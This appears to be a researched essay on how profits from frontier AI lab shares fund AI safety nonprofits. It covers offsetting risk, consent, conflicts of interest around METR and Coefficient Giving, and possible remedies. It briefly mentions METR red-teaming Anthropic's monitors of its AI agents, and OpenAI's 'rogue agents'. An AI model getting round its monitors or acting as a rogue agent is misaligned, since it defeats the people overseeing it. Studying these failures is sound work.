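Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute came about a year after DeepMind was sold, so his profit from the sale could have funded it. But the size of his stake is unknown, he had a much larger fortune from other companies, and there is no documented connection between the sale and the gift. FTX's profit on its Anthropic investment went to FTX's creditors.

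Tallinn's giving more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but this is poor evidence that his Anthropic investment funded it, since his pledge followed the price of ether and Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded. He made over $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025, and neither that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round nor the plan for 2026 showed a large increase before the listing. He may have sold some shares privately, or given more because he expected a gain, but neither is documented.

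The Moskovitz and Tuna stake is harder to follow because the couple have not named the nonprofit that holds it, and no published grant can be traced to it. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood and Moskovitz's gift to MIRI both came after the couple transferred the stake, but the couple had plenty of other money that could have paid for them.

According to Open Philanthropy, by 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which the couple give away their fortune, was already spending at close to the rate needed to use up its money in its founders' lifetimes. The couple don't plan to keep their money, so extra billions from Anthropic would probably lead them to give more. Coefficient Giving's spending more than doubled in 2026, but the organization had also begun to attract other donors, so Anthropic profits may not have contributed to the increase. It is also unclear how much of any increase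 goes to AI.

Looking for individual grants funded by lab profits can also mislead. A donor who expects billions from a lab might sell Facebook shares to pay for safety work today, in which case the lab investment made the grant possible even though none of the lab's money went to the recipient. It is more useful to ask whether the donor gives more in total than they would have without the investment. Outsiders can't tell whether Tallinn or Moskovitz and Tuna do, and the listing is too recent for their published giving to help.

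OpenAI's donors could not profit from their gifts, but those gifts may produce more money for safety than most of the investments. Berger told Smith that one of the OpenAI Foundation's main areas is "AI resilience", society's ability to withstand the harm AI might do. The foundation can draw on a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion in January 2026, but its early donors have no say in what it funds.

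### Can donations make up for added risk?

If an investment brought dangerous AI closer, the investor made other people slightly less safe, and may have to do more than show that the overall effect was good. Roth Tran discusses the philosopher William Irvine, who wrote about the ethics of investing in 1987. Irvine found fault with the ideas that it is wrong to invest in an evil company and wrong to benefit from other people's wrongdoing. He then considered the principle that it is wrong to enable others to do wrong, except when refusing would have even worse consequences.

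Irvine also rejected the excuse that one small purchase makes no difference, because that excuse fails if everybody acts on it. Roth Tran thinks mission hedging probably survives this objection because all the foundations that share a cause together own too little of the companies to increase the harm. Anthropic's Series A is a harder case because its safety-minded backers could well have collectively affected how soon the lab got started.

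A donor who relies on Irvine's exception needs to show that the donations cancel the added risk. They have to be donations the donor would not have made anyway, and they have to lower the same risk, be large enough, and come before the harm.

Moskovitz and Tuna were early signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by rich people to give away most of their wealth. Because they had already committed most of their Facebook money to charity, donating it can't justify a later investment in Anthropic. The grants that Tallinn had to make under his 2020 pledge can't justify his investment either. Donated profits from Anthropic can count toward justifying the investment, after subtracting what the same money would have earned elsewhere.

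Giving to another cause doesn't cancel the risk from AI. Someone who speeds up AI and then pays for malaria nets has saved lives, but everyone still faces the extra danger. Tallinn's giving is well matched to that danger, since most of his 2025 grant round went to AI. Coefficient Giving supports many causes, so Anthropic profits donated through it might not make anyone safer from AI. Even a grant for AI safety can fail to reduce the risk if the research mainly helps labs build more capable models.

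Estimates of how much a donor must give to offset the harm from an investment are largely guesswork. Suppose an investment raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. If $1 billion of safety work lowers that chance by one in a thousand, the donor can offset the added risk with $1 million. If the same $1 billion lowers it by only one in 100,000, the donor needs $100 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so a careful donor would give several times their best estimate to leave a margin for error.

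Timing is the hardest condition for Anthropic's early backers to meet. They may have added to the risk from 2021, but could not easily sell their shares until after the listing. A donor with other wealth can avoid this delay by giving that money early and replacing it later with the profits. In 2021 Tallinn gave $7.6 million more than his pledge required, which might count as an advance on his profits if he gave it only because he had invested.

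An investor's profits and the damage the lab does tend to grow together, for the same reason that mission hedging can work. This makes it less of a problem that the investor adds to the risk immediately but makes the gift only if the shares pay off. If Anthropic had failed in 2022, its backers would have had no profits to give, but the company would also have done much less to speed AI up. The profits and the damage don't match exactly, since a lab that fails may already have trained people for its competitors or pushed them to move faster.

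### Consent and extinction

Even a donor who met all these conditions would have accepted slightly faster AI in return for better-funded safety research without asking the public, and many people might have refused. By comparison, a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even when the operation would improve the patient's chances.

A donor cannot compensate anyone for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay. After an ordinary accident, the person responsible can make up for some of the loss by paying the victims or their families.

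A donor can reply that the donations are meant to prevent the harm, not to compensate for it afterwards. If the investment adds one in a million to the chance of extinction and the donations subtract three in a million, everyone is safer than if the donor had done neither. This reply works better for extinction than for most other harms. A factory owner who poisons one river and cleans up another has hurt some people to help others, but an extinction would kill the same people whether or not the investment contributed to it. Each of them would therefore have reason to prefer that the donor do both rather than neither.

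But the donor may have been able to give the money without investing. Moskovitz and Tuna could have paid for a great deal of safety work from their Facebook fortune and left Anthropic to other investors. This would have left everyone safer still, unless the profits pay for safety work that the couple could not or would not have funded otherwise. Tallinn has a better case. He has given tens of millions of dollars a year, and his Anthropic shares may be worth billions, so the profits could pay for far more safety work than he could otherwise have afforded.

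To accept this reply, the public must also trust the donor's own estimates of how much risk the investment added and how much the giving removed. Donors could make this easier by disclosing what they hold, committing to give it away by a certain date, and publishing the grants. Anthropic's founders have announced how much they intend to give, but they can still change their minds. Moskovitz and Tuna have already given their stake to a nonprofit, but until they name it, outsiders can't check whether the money goes to AI safety.

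## Do these holdings bias the AI safety field?

Profits from lab shares could fund a great deal of safety work but also make that work harder to trust. Some of the researchers who are supposed to judge the frontier labs depend on grants from people who own, or used to own, part of one. The grantmakers also have friends, relatives and former colleagues who work at the labs.

A person has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from a judgment their job requires them to make, such as how dangerous a model is. This creates a risk of bias, though an honest person can have a conflict for years without acting on it. A donor with Anthropic shares might reject a grant application from a group that campaigns to shut down the labs, and sincerely believe the application was weak. A group the donor funds might soften a report on Anthropic because it is worried about its next grant. Even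 if neither happens, people outside the field might assume that both do and ignore the research.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Rejected applications and deleted paragraphs rarely become public, whereas a loss of trust is easy to see.

### Who is tied to whom

The New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine quotes calls Dustin Moskovitz the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, his and Cari Tuna's grantmaker, acknowledged in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged others to correct its blind spots. The statement appears in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, an AI newsletter whose main funder is Coefficient. Coefficient's 2025 grant to Redwood Research was larger than the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended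 that year. A research group that Coefficient turns down has few other places to seek a grant of that size.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded and used to lead Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety grantmaker. He was already close to the Amodeis in 2017 and is now married to Daniela, Anthropic's president. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Transformer, he led the development of the version announced in February 2026, which recommends that independent bodies review the leading companies' safety claims. Groups that Open Philanthropy has supported may therefore review Anthropic under rules he helped to write.

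Other people have moved the same way. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and came to lead its research into how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, and explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient for the OpenAI Foundation, where he leads work on AI for treating disease. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy. Few people know this subject well, so some movement is inevitable, and a lab probably becomes more careful when it hires someone like Carlsmith. But a grantmaker who might later want a job at a lab has a reason not to annoy it.

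The tax returns of Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures Foundation list the couple and Divesh Makan as its three directors. A Divesh Makan is a partner at ICONIQ, the investment firm that led Anthropic's Series F in 2025, and Anthropic quoted him in announcing the round. They are almost certainly the same man, because ICONIQ began by managing money for early Facebook executives.

METR, the nonprofit that tests models, has the most to lose from doubts about its independence. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month earlier, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had answered no and listed METR's ties:

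- METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded.
- Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient.
- METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation, and Coefficient funded that programme.
- METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff, and it discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

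Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. The social ties may matter more. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would fail a similar test.

### The charge that safety groups depend on Anthropic's shares

On 14 September 2026 the blogger Kevin Bass (2026) published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. He wrote that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where their value had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion, and that they now made up most of the portfolio. The foundation is the main funder of the groups around METR. Their funders would fail if Anthropic failed and have more to spend if it prospered. He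 concluded, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll."

Bass added that the same donors fund the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. On his account, their money makes the public more afraid of AI and also pays for the experts who offer to deal with it. He argued that as Anthropic grows, public fear and these experts both become more prominent, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

If a foundation's budget rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, everyone who depends on its grants has some reason to hope the price rises. People tend to believe what suits them, so this incentive could bias grantees' judgment even if nobody lies or breaks a rule.

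The foundation's tax returns do not show whether it owns the shares. The latest return in ProPublica's archive of US charity filings (*Good Ventures Foundation*) covers the year to June 2024, but the couple moved their stake to the unnamed nonprofit in early 2025. The claim that Good Ventures holds the shares is therefore an allegation. It is plausible because the couple already gave through that foundation, but they could have chosen another charity.

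The $7.7 billion figure is also an estimate. According to a report on the Chinese site 凤凰网, it was calculated by multiplying a stake of just under 0.8% by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in its May 2026 funding round. This gives an upper limit because it ignores dilution. Anthropic raised $65 billion in that round alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). The new investors received 6.7% of the company, which would have reduced a 0.8% stake to about 0.75%.

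The older returns allow a rough test of the claim that Anthropic shares make up most of the portfolio. The foundation had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024. If it still had those assets in September 2026 and had also received the Anthropic shares, then worth $7.7 billion, the shares would have been 49% of the total. At a company value of $1.6 trillion, a 0.75% stake is worth $12 billion, which would be 60%. If Bass is right about which nonprofit holds the shares, he was roughly right about how much of the portfolio they made up, and the listing has since strengthened his case.

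He goes too far in claiming that these groups would be crippled or die without Anthropic. Good Ventures Foundation disbursed $377 million to charity in the year to June 2024, before it could have received the shares. Its assets at the time would have covered 21 years of spending at that rate, even with no investment income. Its *Return of Private Foundation* for the previous year lists $2.4 billion of corporate stock and $2.3 billion of other investments, all held before the transfer. Coefficient now spends much more, but even at $1 billion a year the foundation's pre-transfer assets would last about eight years. Moskovitz also has a personal fortune of roughly $10 billion, judging by a comparison in Transformer.

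A single evaluator also has little to gain from protecting a lab's share price. Suppose a foundation has $20 billion, including $12 billion of Anthropic shares, and gives away a tenth of its assets every year. One evaluator gets 1% of the grants, or $20 million. If it publishes a finding that lowers Anthropic's share price by 5%, the foundation loses $600 million, and the evaluator's grant falls by $600,000, or 3%. The evaluator would lose far more if the foundation took offence and stopped the grant. The feelings and friendships of the people who choose grants are therefore a bigger danger than the share price's effect on the size of the grant.

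Some of Bass's evidence is weak. He cites a tax return in which the National Philanthropic Trust reported grants of $78.8 million to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, $61.7 million to RAND and $14.4 million to FAR AI, a safety research group. But the trust runs charitable accounts for many donors and made over 22,000 grants that year, so these sums show little about where Moskovitz's money went. Bass's critics also pointed out that he had found no direct grant from Coefficient or Good Ventures to METR, 凤凰网 reports, though the $10 million that METR received through RAND makes the lack of a direct grant less reassuring.

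### What the funder and the evaluators reply

Asked about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in those disputes. This is fair in that Moskovitz and Tuna gave their shares away, and the staff who recommend grants do not get richer when Good Ventures does. But Berger's answer does not address the fact that a foundation's employees usually want it to have more money to give.

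METR was more specific, telling Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said that it usually applied stricter limits and had turned down donations to remain impartial and be seen as impartial. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. Refusing the labs' money is expensive for METR because it has to compete with them for staff.

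The labs give METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. METR says it uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for testing are hard to object to. Free tokens for METR's own engineering are more like a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them.

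Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR passes a narrow version of this test, since Anthropic does not pay it. Whether it passes a broader version depends on how much weight one gives the free tokens and donors' shares.

### Do funded groups criticise Anthropic?

These holdings do bias the field, at least sometimes. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A committee of the British Parliament took up the report, and Anthropic's head of UK and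 Ireland called the findings serious in a letter to the committee's chair (White 2026).

Neither example is a hard test of bias. Anthropic let METR look for the vulnerabilities and could fix them, and news that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed may please investors as much as it alarms others. It would be stronger evidence against bias if a funded group published something that led Anthropic to lose a major customer or delay a model.

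MIRI is a better example. It wants everyone to stop trying to build superintelligent AI. Stopping would destroy much of Anthropic's value, yet Open Philanthropy has been MIRI's largest donor, and Moskovitz added a gift of his own in 2026. Tallinn funded MIRI in 2025, when, as far as is known, he still owned Anthropic shares. This funding is hard to explain as an attempt by either man to protect his shares.

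Holly Elmore thinks Coefficient does choose its grants that way. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and has said publicly that Coefficient refuses to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is only partial evidence against her explanation, because he made it in his own name and not through Coefficient. Coefficient's staff could also have concluded that protest campaigns don't work, or that PauseAI US is not good at running them. Telling these explanations apart would require the applications Coefficient rejected and its reasons, which grantmakers seldom publish.

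At least one grantee was willing to embarrass its donor. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published Elmore's accusation and disclosed the funding in the same article.

### What medicine knows about sponsors

Medical researchers have better evidence on this problem, because companies pay for many trials of their own drugs and others run similar ones. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed that evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. They collected 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies according to who sponsored them, and pooled the results where they could.

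Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, for instance, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83). Yet they did no worse on the usual checks of method, and did slightly better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got the drug. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks miss whatever causes the difference.

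A sponsor can bias a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, choosing what to measure, or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Some of the gap also has an innocent explanation, since companies prefer to test drugs they already expect to work.

A donor who owns lab shares has much less control over safety research than a drug company has over the trials it sponsors. Moskovitz and Tuna did not commission METR's review of Anthropic, choose its questions or hold its data, so it would be wrong to apply the figure of 1.27 to safety groups that take their money. But a donor who supplies a large part of a field's budget can affect which questions the whole field studies, and Lundh and colleagues did not measure that kind of influence.

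Anthropic's position is much closer to the drug company's. It decides what METR may see, and it removed confidential information from METR's report on its research before publication. White told the committee that it could not have the missing parts because they were commercially sensitive and might help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If the medical evidence is a guide, Anthropic's control over this information is a more likely source of bias than who METR's donors are.

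Outsiders' trust can suffer whether or not any bias exists. Nearly six million people had viewed Bass's post within days, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has long been sceptical about AI doom, shared it. A week later *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the political advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, attacked METR on other grounds. It compared AI evaluators with the experts on disinformation whom the group blames for censorship, and objected to METR's work with RAND because RAND gets over half its money from the US government.

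### How safety funding comes to rest on lab shares

If people who hold shares in AI labs keep their promises to donate, much of the money for AI safety will soon come from those shares, regardless of what Good Ventures owns today. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme through which the company matches their donations, according to Olson, and Anthropic gave three dollars for every dollar that early employees donated.

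Karnofsky has acknowledged, in writing quoted by Transformer, that many of Anthropic's employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might review the company. METR's donation rules exclude companies and executives, but would not always exclude an ordinary engineer at Anthropic. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer looked in March 2026.

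American tax law makes it likely that donors will give charities their shares rather than cash. A donor who gives shares avoids tax on the gain and can also deduct their full market value from taxable income, a double benefit that worries some members of Congress, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. An evaluator that accepted Anthropic shares and kept them would own part of the company it was evaluating. It could avoid this by refusing such gifts or selling the shares immediately.

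Anthropic is also giving as a company, through its Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the initial 5% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so a grantee would in effect be taking money from the lab. The announcement says safety research will mostly stay inside the company, and suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or help workers who lose out to AI. The fund may therefore do little for outside safety groups, and METR couldn't accept the money anyway under its own policy.

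The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI, planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It appoints OpenAI's board, and the two boards largely overlap, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A group that takes the foundation's money and then evaluates OpenAI has a much clearer conflict of interest than METR has with Good Ventures.

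Nan Ransohoff estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees account for $370 billion in new charitable assets, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Ransohoff thinks their yearly giving could approach $100 billion if the labs' valuations double and donors give faster.

More donors would improve the field by making it less dependent on Coefficient. If an Anthropic employee stopped funding a researcher for criticising Anthropic, the researcher might get money from the OpenAI Foundation instead. But donors from every lab share an interest in AI companies continuing to grow. This could leave plenty of money for testing models but very little for people who want to stop the labs from training them.

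### What happens if lab shares fall

TNW argues that outside scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Its example is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. If lab shares fell sharply, such work would have less funding, perhaps just when an accident had made it urgent.

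If lab shares fall in price, the size of the cut to the safety budget depends on the fraction of the budget that comes from those shares. If donors give a fixed percentage of what their shares are worth and everyone else gives as before, the budget shrinks by the percentage fall in price multiplied by that fraction.

| Part of the safety budget that comes from lab shares | Loss if prices fall by 30% | Loss if prices fall by 50% | Loss if prices fall by 80% |
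|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Half | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Two thirds | 20% | 33% | 53% |
| Nine tenths | 27% | 45% | 72% |

If lab wealth added $2 billion a year to a field that now spends about $1 billion, two thirds of the budget would come from lab shares. If share prices then halved, the field would lose $1 billion a year. It would still have twice its present budget, but groups that had hired staff and rented offices in the expectation of $3 billion would struggle to pay for them. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported three days after the listing that charities had already begun to plan for growth.

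Donors can limit the effect of a fall in share prices by basing each year's gifts on the average value of their shares over three years. If the shares suddenly lost half their value, giving would be 17% below its earlier level in the first year, 33% below in the second and 50% below in the third, which would give a research group time to look for other money. Paying for several years in advance would protect the group better.

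### Remedies

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders can judge the conflict for themselves | The conflict itself |
| Recusal | People with close ties stay out of particular decisions | The foundation's interest in the share price |
| Moving the shares to a separate nonprofit | The donor no longer profits personally | Grantees may still depend on the shares |
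| Selling the shares | The budget no longer depends on one lab | Friendships, marriages and job moves |
| Pooled funding | No single donor can punish a grantee | Little improvement if all the donors hold lab shares |
| Public funding | Private donors lose their hold over evaluators | Political pressure and trouble keeping staff |

Disclosure takes little effort, and some foundations already do it well. The Minderoo Foundation of Andrew and Nicola Forrest, whose fortune comes from the Australian mining company Fortescue, had A$7.0 billion in June 2025. Its *Financial Report 2024/2025* states that A$3.7 billion of this was in Fortescue shares, which brought in A$487.9 million of the foundation's A$661.4 million investment income. Readers can calculate that the foundation had 53% of its wealth in one company and got 74% of its investment income from it. Moskovitz and Tuna could settle the factual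 part of Bass's charge by naming the nonprofit that holds their stake and publishing similar figures.

Recusal works for a grantmaker with a large staff, where an employee can hand a decision about a friend's employer to a colleague. It is harder at METR, which has about 35 employees, many of them from the same small community. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would at least show how many people would have to recuse themselves.

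Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their own profit by moving their shares to a nonprofit. But if they also choose who gets the proceeds, grantees have as much reason to please them as before. The transfer would do more to reduce bias if independent trustees controlled the shares and had to sell them by a certain date. California took a related approach in the 1990s, when it let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only after they had permanently set aside their charitable assets for the public, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

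Of these steps, only selling removes a donor's interest in the share price, and large foundations have done it. The Gates Foundation Trust sold its last Microsoft shares, worth about $3 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. But if the couple's nonprofit had sold in early 2025 for $500 million, it would have missed gains of up to $11.5 billion, enough to pay for the whole AI safety field at its present size for more than a decade. Now that the shares trade publicly, it could sell in stages and give up much less if the price keeps rising.

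Since changing its name, Coefficient has moved towards pooling donors' money, with separate funds for AI safety and other causes that outside donors can join. Pooling makes any one donor's displeasure matter less, but it would also give Coefficient's staff even more say over what the field studies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund partly avoids concentrating influence in its staff by using outside evaluators.

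Governments could pay evaluators directly, though Foundation for Freedom Online would presumably distrust the result even more. Who can end the arrangement may matter more than who pays. The US agency that supervises national banks is funded largely by fees from those banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings. METR's researchers can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Gyges argues that Anthropic could instead have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers. Such a contract would protect an evaluator whether it was funded by Moskovitz, the government or Anthropic.
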